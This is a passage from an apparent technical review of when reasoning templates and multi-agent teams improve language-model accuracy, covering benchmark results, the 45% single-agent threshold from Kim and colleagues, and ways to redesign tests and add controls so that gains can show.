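| AIME (competition mathematics) | 133 | 10 | 3 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 198 | 17 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (mathematics) | 500 | 41 | 40 |

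On AIME, Opus made only five errors when it reasoned freely, so the template could fix at most five answers but could spoil 128. It fixed three and spoiled ten, a difference that is suggestive but not significant (p = 0.09). Pooling AIME and GPQA gives p = 0.024, but the paper labels this test exploratory.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the totals differ by one answer even though 81 answers changed. The template may have helped on some problems and hurt on others, or the changes may be noise, as the paper assumes. A second run without the template would test whether they are noise.

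Breaking results down by subject can also reveal effects that cancel out in the combined score. On law, philosophy and physics questions together, the JSON template raised Haiku's score by 2.3 points. It raised the law score by 15 points, perhaps because comparing the options one by one helps there, and lowered the physics score by 13. Each subject had 100 questions and a single run, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

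If a structure displaces useful reasoning, letting the model reason before it applies the structure should restore the lost accuracy. GPT-4o-mini scored 59.6% when it reasoned freely, 37.4% when it filled in the JSON template as it worked, and 56.7% when it reasoned first and then put the result into JSON. None of its replies had reached the length limit, so truncation, which explained Haiku's loss, can't explain this one. The two-stage prompt also gave different instructions, but the recovery suggests that GPT-4o-mini could solve most of these problems and that filling in the template interfered.

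### Structure that supplies missing information

A model can't already be doing something that requires information it doesn't have. *Select-then-Solve* (Zhou, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of organising a model's work on ten benchmarks. Two of them, direct answering and step-by-step prompting, used no tools. The other four let the model search the web and run Python code. In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using a tool. In Plan-Execute it writes a plan first, in Reflection it criticises and revises a draft, and in ReCode it works through programs. The table shows GPT-5's accuracy on three of the benchmarks.

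| Method | MATH500 (100 tasks) | GAIA (50 tasks) | HumanEval (100 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 86% | 28% | 85% |
| Step by step | 84% | 40% | 70% |
| ReAct | 80% | 72% | 86% |
| Plan-Execute | 75% | 68% | 35% |
| Reflection | 69% | 58% | 85% |
| ReCode | 86% | 38% | 95% |

On MATH500, a set of competition problems, no method beat a direct answer. On GAIA, whose questions require a model to look things up, ReAct raised GPT-5's score from 28% to 72%. This net gain of 22 questions out of 50 is at least 3.1 standard errors from zero, however much the questions answered correctly with and without ReAct overlap. GPT-5 could work through the mathematics without help, but reasoning alone could not supply facts it had never learned. An intervention ceiling therefore applies to a particular combination of structure, model and task, and GPT-5 could still benefit from added structure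 on other tasks.

ReCode had the same tools as ReAct but reached only 38% on GAIA, so performance seems to depend on how a method leads the model to use its tools as well as on access to them. Zhou and colleagues treated tools as part of each method, so the experiment doesn't isolate the two influences. Running ReAct without web search, or giving the direct-answer prompt a search tool, would help to separate them.

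On GAIA, ReAct added 16 points for Qwen3-30B, 26 for Gemini 3 Flash, 38 for Qwen3-Max and 44 for GPT-5, so the weaker models did not benefit more. This makes sense if a model must be able to search well and combine what it finds to benefit from ReAct.

The null result on MATH500 may partly reflect the grader. Zhou and colleagues extracted numerical answers and compared them with the key, but some MATH problems have algebraic expressions or coordinates as answers. GPT-5 scored 90% on AIME, which is harder but has only whole-number answers. Its 86% on MATH500 could therefore be close to a label ceiling, and one should read the 14 failed answers before attributing it to an intervention ceiling.

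The MATH500 results also don't show that structure compensates for a model's weakness, although the paper cites them for this. In the paper's full results, Qwen3-30B scored 42% with direct answers and at most 34% with any other method. But the text reports that the best method gained 23 points for Qwen3-30B and zero for GPT-5.

GPT-5's score on HumanEval's programming problems fell from 85% to 70%, which looks like displacement. Zhou and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning degraded the code. The loss is significant whichever answers changed, but its cause is uncertain. The same step-by-step prompt improved the other three models by 9 to 46 points. Qwen3-30B scored 18% with direct answers and 96% with ReCode, and such a wide gap may mean that the grader failed to find the code in many direct answers. It could also have missed code in GPT-5's step-by-step replies. Running the code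 from the failed replies by hand would show whether the programs were wrong.

Extra structure can be expensive even when it changes few answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5 with Reflection cost 9.4 times as much as GPT-5 answering directly and got one more question right out of 50.

### Guidance that helped stronger models more

In some experiments, a reasoning template helped the more capable models and hurt the weaker ones. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) began with the first check in this section's opening table, which is to read what models do unprompted. They labelled 192,000 reasoning transcripts from 18 models for 28 elements of reasoning, such as setting goals, checking steps and working backwards from the answer.

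The models had nearly all of these elements but often used them at the wrong time. Most often, they started building a solution before working out what the problem involved, whereas in successful transcripts, identifying the important features and constraints came first. Li and colleagues turned the successful patterns into instructions. For a dilemma, the model had to identify the conflicting positions, then think of ways to resolve the conflict, then trace the consequences of each resolution.

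This guidance raised the accuracy of the study's strongest models by 9.7 points on ill-structured problems, which have no single clear route to an answer, and by 18.8 points on dilemmas. Weaker models lost accuracy. The Decoder's report on the paper's first version listed Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B and several larger models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs among those that gained. Hermes-3-Llama-3-8B and DeepScaleR-1.5B lost accuracy, by up to 70% on some well-structured tasks.

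These were open models from 2025 or earlier, so "strongest" does not mean the strongest commercial systems of the time. The two groups did not divide neatly by size. According to The Decoder, Qwen3-8B gained, while the much larger OpenThinker-32B gained on some kinds of problem and lost on others. The ability to follow a long set of instructions may matter as much as the ability to reason.

The result fits the other evidence if we account for the type of problem. A capable model probably already works through a standard mathematics problem in a suitable order, so guidance is redundant. The transcripts showed that it often didn't do so on a dilemma, even though it could when told to. Reading the baseline transcripts can therefore suggest in advance where a template would help.

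An effect can also reverse between models when neither scores near the top of the scale. In *Scaffolding the Strategist*, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini, both from 2025, answered eight questions about how competing firms choose locations and prices. GPT-5-mini is a reasoning model, so it works through a problem internally before replying. GPT-5.2 scored the answers from 0 to 10. The baselines averaged 6.25 and 6.55, so a measurement ceiling can't explain the results.

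| Instruction | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to a framework before solving | +0.21 | −0.63 |
| State principles, then predict, then decide | −0.40 | +0.31 |
| Argue against your own conclusion | −0.57 | −1.47 |

The paper's tests show that the two models responded differently in the first two rows (p = 0.040 and 0.002, respectively). Both rows look like crossovers, but a true crossover also requires the effect on each model to be real. The three-stage instruction lowered GPT-4.1-mini's score on all eight questions, which is unlikely to be chance. GPT-5-mini's gain from it, calculated from the published per-question scores, is only about 1.8 standard errors from zero. The instruction clearly suited GPT-5-mini better than GPT-4.1-mini, but it may not have improved GPT-5-mini's answers.

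To explain the pattern, the paper proposes that structure helps when it supplies something a model lacks and hurts when it duplicates something the model already does. On this account, a reasoning model already commits to a framework internally, so telling it to do so interferes, while the three stages organise its thinking. But one could just as easily have predicted that a reasoning model already separates principles from decisions, which would make the three-stage instruction the redundant one. To test the explanation, researchers would need to identify from baseline transcripts which steps each model omits, predict which instruction will help, and then check the prediction on new questions and more than one model of each kind.

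## Judging whether more agents help a capable single agent

Teams of AI agents are another kind of added structure that can be redundant or harmful for a capable model. An agent is a language model that works in repeated steps, choosing an action such as a web search, reading the result and choosing the next one. Several agents can divide a task or check one another's work, but communicating takes effort. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, posted in December 2025, Kim, Gu and colleagues studied when a team is worth that effort. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a later version as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026). The study's best-known result is that adding more agents is unlikely to help once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks.

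### The experiment

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team.

| Architecture | How the agents work | Average turns per task |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 7.2 |
| Independent | Three agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them | 11.4 |
| Decentralised | Three agents exchange messages in rounds and agree on an answer | 26.1 |
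| Centralised | An orchestrator gives work to three other agents, then checks and combines it | 27.7 |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator directs the agents, who can also message one another | 44.3 |

The first version of the study tested 180 configurations, each combining one of nine models, one of five architectures and one of four benchmarks. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and ranged from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5. The later version added two benchmarks, each tested with eight models, for a total of 260 configurations. Configurations attempted 50–100 tasks each on the original benchmarks but only 20 on the new ones, which were expensive to run.

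Every architecture had the same tools and task prompts. Kim and colleagues also report equal budgets, averaging 4,800 tokens (pieces of words) per task, but their other figures suggest that the budgets differed. The single agent could take at most ten steps, while the centralised team's three working agents could take up to 45 between them. The published success rates per 1,000 tokens imply that the teams used roughly 1.3 to 4.8 times as many tokens as the single agent.

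### Large gains and large losses

The table shows average success rates across models, in order of the single agent's score.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on websites | 31.8% | 34.7% | about 21% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | about 55% |
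| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing problems in software | 52.2% | 51.1% | 44.4% |
| PlanCraft | Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | 17.0% |
| Workbench | Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | about 56% |

The largest gain relative to the single agent's score was 80.8% (28 points), for centralised teams on financial analysis. The largest loss was 70.0% (40 points), for independent teams on PlanCraft. Across all teams and benchmarks, gains and losses nearly cancelled, and the average relative change was −0.3%.

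The single agent's score also limits the relative gain from adding more agents. On PlanCraft, the single agent succeeds on 56.8% of tasks, so the largest possible improvement is 76%, and a gain of 80.8% would have been impossible. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026) proposes a similar measure, the ratio of a team's performance to a single agent's under equal computing resources. That ratio can reach 2.2 when the single agent scores 45%, but only 1.05 when it scores 95%.

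### Why coordination can cost more than it adds

Records of the agents' work suggest why the results for financial analysis and PlanCraft were so different. A financial question often has parts that agents can research separately. In one example, the first agent studied news and regulation, the second read company filings, and the third assessed the effect on operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent had to make these searches one after another and covered less material.

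In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent and the inventory to another, but only the third agent did necessary work, because looking up a recipe is instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory.

Kim and colleagues attribute the losses to coordination overhead. A single agent keeps everything it has seen in one record. Agents in a team each see part of the work and have to summarise it for the others, which uses up budget and loses detail. As the single agent improves, it leaves fewer failures for a team to fix, but the communication overhead remains.

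Other experiments also found large drawbacks to coordination. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that leading coding agents lost nearly half their capability when they worked in pairs. *OpenAI single-agent LLM architecture reduces computational overhead relative to multi-agent orchestration* tested GPT-5.5 on simulated decisions for a Mars rover. The multi-agent team used 3,160 tokens per decision, compared with 548 for the single agent, but did not perform better overall.

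It is less clear which drawback of using several agents matters most. If the teams in Kim and colleagues' experiment did use more tokens than the single agent, their losses are less likely to come from a shortage of tokens and more likely to come from splitting information between agents.

The spread of errors between agents may also matter, but one widely quoted figure overstates it. In their January 2026 summary, *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, Kim and Liu wrote that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. The later version of the paper explains that these figures estimate the extra computation caused by coordination failures. The teams failed at most about 1.3 times as many tasks as the single agent.

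Splitting up work can be worth the overhead when a single agent struggles to handle all the information. The Decoder describes a separate study in which teams outperformed a single agent on badly corrupted text because dividing the work helped them pick out the relevant parts. Teams in that study also gained more when they used weaker models.

### Where the 45% threshold comes from

Kim and colleagues derived the threshold from a regression, a formula that predicts each configuration's success rate from 19 terms. These include the model's general capability, the numbers of tools and agents, the single-agent baseline and several measures of coordination. One term multiplies the baseline by the logarithm of one plus the number of agents. Its coefficient was −0.408 in the first version and −0.236 in the later one. A negative coefficient means that each additional agent helps less when the baseline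 is higher.

The regression first converts both quantities to standard deviations from their averages. In the later version, the predicted effect of increasing the agent term by one standard deviation is

effect = 0.040 − 0.236 × baseline

More agents lower the predicted success rate by about 20 points when the single-agent baseline is one standard deviation above average, and raise it by about 28 points when the baseline is one standard deviation below. The effect is zero at 0.040/0.236 = 0.17 standard deviations above average, which Kim and colleagues convert to a single-agent success rate of about 45%.

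This calculation changes the number of agents but holds the other terms constant, including the measures of extra turns and duplicated work. Replacing a single agent with a team changes all of these at once, so the formula doesn't directly predict the effect of the switch.

The threshold also depends on which benchmarks the study included. The six single-agent scores in the table average 45.5%, almost the same as the threshold. The two are close because a straight-line formula must switch from gain to loss near the average baseline when the coefficient for the number of agents on its own is close to zero, and here it is 0.040. A set of easier benchmarks could therefore have produced a higher threshold.

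The 95% interval for that coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the other coefficient were known exactly, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average baseline to 0.66 above it.

### A limit with ample headroom

If teams stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks, the limit comes from what the teams add, which makes it an intervention ceiling. It can't be a measurement ceiling, because a single agent at that level still fails about 55% of the tasks.

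At a baseline of 45%, a structure breaks even when its rescue rate is 0.82 times its harm rate. For example, a team that fixes 20% of the single agent's failures gains 11 points from those fixes, so it makes no net difference only if it also fails about 24% of the tasks the single agent completes.

The losses on PlanCraft were far larger. Single agents scored 56.8% and independent teams scored 17.0%, so the teams must have failed at least 70% of the tasks that single agents completed. Testing on harder tasks of the same kind would not make such a team useful. The developers would need to change how it divides the work or use a single agent instead.

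A measurement ceiling could matter in a few cases. Gemini 3 Flash, a newer model that appears in the detailed results, scored 80% working alone on the sample from SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's audit of the full benchmark suggests a label ceiling of no more than about 84%, so a team of agents might have had little room to improve.

### How well the threshold holds up

The single agent's score poorly predicts which benchmarks benefit from teams. Single agents scored between 32% and 35% on web browsing, command-line work and financial analysis, but only financial analysis showed a large gain from teams. Single agents scored well above 45% on both PlanCraft and Workbench, but every kind of team did much worse than a single agent on PlanCraft, while decentralised teams gained 3.5 points on Workbench. Whether agents can work on parts of a task separately seems to matter more than how well one agent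 does alone.

With only six benchmarks, a regression can't easily separate these two influences. Configurations on the same benchmark share tasks and tools, and when Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the term behind the threshold had a p-value of 0.105. The p-value was 0.004 when the analysis treated all 260 configurations as independent.

They nevertheless describe the threshold as their best-supported finding, because the baseline itself remained a significant predictor (p = 0.004). Its coefficient is positive, which means that teams score higher on tasks where single agents also score higher. This does not show whether teams gain less on those tasks. A term that multiplies the baseline by the estimate of error amplification provides better support. Its coefficient is negative and remained significant after the same adjustment (p = 0.030), but not after a separate correction for testing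 19 terms at once.

The regression also explained less when Kim and colleagues added benchmarks. The first version reported an R² of 0.513, so the formula accounted for about half of the variation in success rates. With six benchmarks, R² on configurations left out of the fitting was 0.373. It rose to 0.413 when the researchers measured capability by each model's single-agent scores on those benchmarks. A formula with only general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360. Adding the single-agent baseline to a formula that already described the team's coordination lowered R² slightly, from 0.363 to 0.358.

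The full formula was better at choosing between architectures than at predicting scores. It picked the best architecture for 87% of the configurations left out of the fitting, but these came from benchmarks used in the fitting. On web browsing, it wrongly predicted that the hybrid team would be best for each of three newer models.

### The 94% success rate

The two added benchmarks test the threshold more directly, because the first version had proposed it before Kim and colleagues tried them. They report that the threshold correctly predicted the effect of teams in 94% of 16 pairings of a model with a benchmark. The published scores reproduce this figure if the rule predicts that the best of the four teams will beat the single agent when the single agent scores below 45%, and that no team will when it scores 45% or above. The only exception is GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, which scored 65%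 alone and 70% in a decentralised team.

This criterion is easy to meet below the threshold, because with four teams and only 20 tasks, one team will often beat the single agent by luck. In three of the cases counted as successes, the best team completed just one more task than the single agent. If the single agent is compared with the average of the four teams instead of the best one, the rule is right in 13 of the 16 cases, or 81%.

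The evidence above the threshold is stronger. Nine single agents, including Gemini 3 Flash, scored 45% or more, and each was compared with four teams, giving 36 comparisons. The team did worse in 34, tied in one and won in one. The average loss was about 14 points. The comparisons are not independent, because the four for each agent share a baseline, but a pattern this consistent is unlikely to be noise alone.

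Some of the decline must be an artefact of plotting gain against baseline, because a lucky baseline run makes the gain look smaller. Across the 18 pairs of model and benchmark in the detailed results, the average team's gain fell by 0.42 points for each extra point of baseline. With 20 tasks per score, random variation could account for at most about 0.18 of that. Oldham's check also points to a real effect, because teams brought the models' scores closer together. The standard deviation was 24 points for single agents and 12 to 19 points for the four kinds of team.

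The threshold is lower for the average team. A straight line through the same 18 pairs crosses zero at a baseline of about 35%. The 45% rule is therefore better for predicting whether at least one of the four teams will help than whether a typical one will.

Kim and colleagues reasonably conclude in the journal version that the threshold is "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle." For a coding task like those in SWE-bench Verified, a strong single agent is a sensible first choice. The rule is less useful for a new type of task, especially one that agents can divide as easily as financial analysis.

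The researchers' broader conclusions have also changed. In January, Kim and Liu wrote that smarter models "accelerate" the need for teams if the architecture is right, while the title of the journal version suggests that capable models can outgrow them. On web browsing, GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% with its best team. Gemini 3 Pro, which has the same general capability score, rose from 36% to 50%. General capability is therefore not enough to tell whether a team will help, because two equally capable models can have different baselines on the same task.

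### Varied agents

Most of these teams used several copies of one model, which tend to make the same mistakes. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that adding identical agents soon brought little improvement, while adding agents with different models, prompts or tools continued to help. Two varied agents could match or outperform 16 identical ones.

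The paper attributes the early limit to the similarity of the agents' outputs. A standard formula for averaging estimates shows how strong this effect can be. If the errors of n estimates have a pairwise correlation of ρ, their average is as precise as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.5, averaging 16 estimates is only as precise as averaging about 1.9 independent ones, and adding more estimates can never raise that number above two. Agents do more than average numbers, but by analogy, two agents with unrelated errors could match 16 similar ones.

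*MoCo* (2026), which compared many ways of combining models, also found that diversity helped most. Combined models outperformed individual ones in 61% of cases. Some of the methods merge the models' parameters instead of having the models exchange messages, so the 61% is not a success rate for teams of agents.

Kim and colleagues found less benefit from mixing models. They tested 13 mixed teams on web browsing and compared each with a team that used only its stronger model. The seven centralised teams scored 12.6 points lower on average, and the six decentralised ones scored 2 points higher. The researchers found no evidence that mixing models avoids the threshold.

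However, this was a limited test of diversity. Twelve of the 13 teams combined a strong and a weak model from the same company, so the two models differed more in ability than in the kinds of mistakes they were likely to make. Single agents also averaged only 32% on this benchmark, well below the level at which teams are supposed to stop helping.

A better test would use tasks on which single agents score well above 45%. It would compare one agent, several copies of it, and several equally capable agents with different models or tools, giving each setup the same total budget. If only the varied team improved on the single agent, the null result for identical agents would reflect their shared mistakes, not a general limit on teamwork.

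## Redesigning the test so that a gain can show

A null result is weak evidence against a template or a team of agents if the test could not have shown a gain. Researchers can redesign such a test in six main ways. It makes sense to try them in the order below, because scoring errors carry over into every later result.

| Change to the test | What it can settle | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
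| Correct the answer key and the grader | Whether bad scoring hid a gain | Whether the structure helps on harder questions |
| Use harder questions | Whether the structure helps when the model has more errors to fix | Whether it is worth using on the original questions |
| Replace pass/fail with a graded score | Whether the structure improves answers that already pass | Whether it makes more answers correct |
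| Require success on every try | Whether the structure makes the model more reliable | Whether the model solves new problems or only makes fewer slips |
| Add questions of the same kind | Whether a small gain is real | Whether a larger gain is possible on another test |
| Restrict the model | Whether the structure can replace an ability the model normally uses | Whether it helps the model in normal use |

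### Correcting the scores and choosing harder questions

Correcting the scores raises the label ceiling and can reveal differences that scoring errors had hidden. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) looked at the top 30 coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. Other researchers had re-checked the agents' accepted solutions with stricter tests, which rejected 17.7% of them for the median agent. The correction reduced the number of agents statistically tied for first place from 23 to five.

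Harder questions need the same checks. One way to find them is to reject any question that leading models can answer, as Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) did for *Humanity's Last Exam*. But this filter also lets through questions with wrong answer keys, which models only appear to fail. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a close review of 99 physics questions from the exam that found incorrect or physically impossible reference answers for 16.

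A test labeled "hard" may have fewer questions on which a model's results can change. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, screened candidate tests before comparing three GPT models. They took 30 questions from each test, asked every model each question ten times, and counted the questions that at least one model got right between 10% and 90% of the time. These made up 43% of the sample from SuperGPQA, a graduate-level knowledge test, but only 23% of the sample from its hard subset. With 30 questions per sample, the difference could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to prefer the hard subset.

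Xu and Wu's criterion suits comparing model versions. A team testing added structure should also keep questions the model always misses, as long as the answer key is correct, because the structure might supply what the model lacks.

### Why retesting failed questions produces a false gain

A harder test built from the questions a model failed once can show a gain even if the added structure does nothing. Suppose a model always answers 1,700 of 2,000 questions correctly, always misses 100, and has an even chance of getting each of the other 200 right. In one run, it misses about 200 questions, including about 100 that it had an even chance of getting right. When asked those 200 again with the same prompt, it gets about 50 right, so its score on this "hard" set rises from 0% to 25%.

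Doctors face the same problem, known as regression to the mean. *The need to control for regression to the mean* explains that people usually seek treatment when their symptoms are at their worst, so many would have improved anyway. Medical trials account for this by giving some patients a placebo. For AI models, the remedy is to choose the hard questions from one set of runs, discard those answers, and run both the baseline and the structured condition again. In the example, the fresh baseline also scores about 25%, so the structure has to beat 25% rather than zero.

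Xu and Wu kept their screening answers out of the main analysis for this reason. Similarly, *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) used past runs to choose a smaller set of tasks and evaluated that choice only on later runs.

Fresh runs remove the effect of luck, but the chosen questions may still be unusually hard for the model that helped to choose them. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, studied this with stored results from BigCodeBench, a programming test, keeping only tasks that fewer than half of a panel of eight models had solved. Being on the panel lowered a model's score by 4.05 points when Li scored the answers used for filtering, and by 1.24 points when Li scored the model's answers to another version of the prompts. If a team chose tasks this way and reused the old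 answers as its baseline, a new prompt could therefore appear to gain almost three points without any real improvement.

Choosing questions that the baseline usually misses also hides harm, because it leaves out questions that the baseline gets right and the structure could make it get wrong. *Beyond the Mean* compared two Llama versions. Of the 454 questions on which the old version did worst, 163 showed a reliable improvement and none showed a decline, although overall accuracy rose by only 1.6 points.

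It is safer to define difficulty without using the baseline model's answers, for example by the number of reasoning steps a question needs. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) uses both approaches to test AI judges, which pick the better of two answers. One hard set contains 245 pairs that at least one of the seven judges had got wrong, so it is skewed toward the judges' own weaknesses. The other contains 139 pairs that an AI model made harder by adding a small flaw to the better answer and true statements to the worse one.

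### Scores that continue past the pass mark

On a pass/fail test, a program that barely meets the required speed scores the same as one that runs ten times as fast. Partial credit has the same limit if it stops increasing at a reference, such as an expert's result. Dong and colleagues call these scores capped.

Dong and colleagues measured the effect of capping scores at a human's level on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests in which entrants search for the best solution they can find. The official score, based on contest performance, separated the top ten models into three statistically distinct groups. When they rescored the same runs as pass or fail against the median human contestant, all ten models tied, even though nearly half of the runs in the whole dataset had beaten that human. Adding partial credit below the human's level did not separate the models, but adding credit above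 it restored all three groups.

Raising the pass mark can replace a ceiling for strong models with a floor for weak ones, which would distort any comparison of how much each gains from added structure. When the pass mark was set at the contest winner's result, the ten best models released since the start of 2026 separated into two groups, but 89% of the earlier models scored zero on every task.

Dong and colleagues propose a score based on the ratio between a result J and two fixed results, a baseline and a reference:

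score = log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base)

Scores are limited to the range 0 to 3, and any result that fails the validity checks scores 0. Suppose a baseline program takes 80 seconds and an expert's takes 20. A 40-second program scores 0.5, a 20-second program 1, and a 5-second program 2. If a template cut the running time from 20 seconds to 5, this score would double, but a pass/fail test against the expert would show no change.

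The logarithm gives every halving of the running time the same value and makes the score independent of the unit of measurement. The limit of 3 keeps one task from dominating the average, as it otherwise could when the reference barely beats the baseline. Without the limit, a single task on one benchmark would have accounted for a third of the total score, even though its expert solution was only 0.1% faster than the original.

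To see what ordinary tests discard, the researchers re-ran 13 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 whose tests measure a quantity, such as running time, but report only whether it met a threshold. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro were statistically tied on pass/fail, but their measured results sometimes differed widely. On a portfolio-optimisation task that all three passed every time, Claude's median speedup was 10.9-fold, compared with 1.3-fold for the other two. On a task that involved recovering a neural network, the models' median errors ranged from 0.016 to 0.60, a 37-fold difference. Each model attempted each task only three times, so these results are better evidence of large differences on particular tasks than of which model is best overall.

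Many tests have no such quantity to grade. Only 18 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks had one, and none of the 30 SWE-bench Verified tasks that Dong and colleagues examined did. Graded scores can also be worse than pass/fail when pass/fail already works. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning contests, pass/fail separated the top ten models into four groups, while the graded score separated them into three.

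For questions with a single right answer, researchers can instead grade the probability that the model assigns to that answer. *Signal and Noise* (2025) found that this made experiments on small models a better guide to decisions about larger ones on 90% of benchmarks. This method requires access to the model's probabilities.

### Requiring success on every try

Another way to create room for improvement is to ask each question several times and give credit only if every answer is right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) does this with 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts form 136 families of four closely related versions. The strictest score is the probability that a model answers all four versions correctly four times each, which takes 16 right answers.

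The five best models answered 96–98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% on the strict score. For the strict score, Kelly and colleagues collected six answers to each prompt and calculated the chance that four of them, drawn at random, would all be right. A model that gets five of the six right (83%) therefore scores only 33% on that prompt. The score for a family of four prompts is the product of the four prompt scores.

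The strict score makes small differences much larger. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the strict score. But the strict score also increases the noise, so the extra room for improvement does not always make a test more sensitive. The published results for different levels of reasoning effort include both outcomes.

| Model, low to highest effort | Gain on a single try | Gain on the strict score |
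|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.9 ± 2.4 points | 18.1 ± 8.2 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.4 ± 3.3 points | 8.2 ± 10.6 points |

The margins of error are rough 95% figures that treat the errors at the two effort levels as independent. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the gain grew about sixfold under the strict score and the margin just over threefold, so the strict score was better at detecting the difference. For Claude Fable 5.2, the gain and the margin grew by about the same factor, so the strict score was no more informative than the ordinary one.

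A higher strict score may mean that a model makes fewer slips or that it solves prompts it used to miss every time. Across the models tested, each kind of failure accounted for about half of the missing points. Teams should therefore also publish the single-try score and the number of prompts the model never gets right. Wrong answer keys also lower scores more under this rule. If 1% of the prompts had a wrong key and each belonged to a different family, a model that answered every prompt correctly could score no higher than 96%.

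Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one of several models had failed during development. Sixteen of the 18 models they tested came out after development ended, so simple regression to the mean cannot explain the results for those sixteen. But the prompts were still chosen to expose weaknesses, so the scores do not measure how reliable the models are in everyday use.

### Adding questions or restricting the model

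Adding more questions of the same kind narrows the confidence interval but creates no headroom. Restricting the model creates headroom only on tasks that depend on the restricted ability. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its strict score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision tasks. A reasoning template would therefore have much more room to help the restricted model on mathematical and algorithmic tasks than on vision tasks.

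If a template helps the restricted model but not the full one, the full model may already do what the template specifies. That conclusion requires a test on which the full model has room to improve. Otherwise, a measurement ceiling would explain the pattern just as well.

### Positive controls

A redesigned test may still be unable to detect a gain. Researchers can check this with a positive control, a change they know will help, such as adding a fact that the question requires and the model lacks. If the score rises clearly, then scores have room to rise, the grader gives better answers higher scores, and the sample is large enough to detect a gain of that size. If the score doesn't rise clearly, a null result for the template is only weak evidence that the template doesn't help.

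Researchers often leave out the positive control. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) reports a null result from an experiment on how the format of a written theory affects the code a language model writes from it. The paper acknowledges that, without a positive control, nobody knows whether the experiment was sensitive enough to detect an effect.

The positive control should produce a gain about as large as the one the team wants to detect. Giving the model the whole answer would raise almost any score, but it wouldn't show that the test can detect a two-point improvement. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026) had a similar problem in its analysis of people's physiological responses. Its positive controls worked, but a power calculation showed that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect in an individual.

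One solution is to supply the missing fact on a random share of the questions. If supplying the fact on every question raises the score by ten points, supplying it on a random fifth of them should raise the score by about two.

### Controls for extra computation

Added structure usually makes a model write more, and extra writing can help regardless of its content. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), Kimi, an open-weight model, scored 27.3% on a task that involved adding two facts, and 35.6% with 50 counting tokens ("1 2 3" and so on) between the question and the answer. A fair test of a template therefore needs a control that uses about the same amount of computation without the template's content.

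Sarwar, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Thoughts for Improved Reasoning and Context Pruning*, built such a control for training data. They trained Llama-Nemotron-8B on a million worked solutions to mathematics problems, which they had divided into steps, adding a short conclusion after each step. For the control, they replaced every word of the conclusions with a meaningless filler symbol, keeping the length the same.

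| Training data | Average on seven mathematics tests | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original solutions | 71.0% | – |
| Filler in place of conclusions | 72.2% | 1.69% |
| Structured solutions | 73.6% | 3.66% |

Nearly half of the gain therefore appeared without any useful conclusions. Sarwar and colleagues suggest that the content of the conclusions may explain the rest, but the evidence for this is weak. The average gives every test equal weight, and two of them, AIME24 and AMC23, have only 30 and 40 questions. Structured training beat filler by two questions on AIME24 and one on AMC23. Those three questions account for 1.3 of the 1.4 points separating the two conditions.

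The same kind of control is easy to build for prompts. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) compared data-science instructions with equally long instructions for organising office supplies. In *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), adding French–English vocabulary to a very small model's prompts raised its score by 2.33 points, but adding unrelated text raised it by 2.60, so the vocabulary itself apparently contributed nothing.

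For teams of agents, the natural control is a majority vote over several independent answers from one model. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared debate with this control for 23 small models. Three agents debating for three rounds scored 3.3 to 6.6 points above a single agent on the three tests with headroom, but a vote over nine independent answers from one model did at least as well as the debate. *PACE* (2026) summarises several other equal-budget comparisons, in which debate usually had no advantage.

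### From the pattern to the explanation

The table lists the explanation that best fits each pattern of results. More than one row can apply. The checks on scoring and sensitivity come first because the later rows are unreliable if either check fails.

| Observed pattern | Best-supported explanation |
|---|---|
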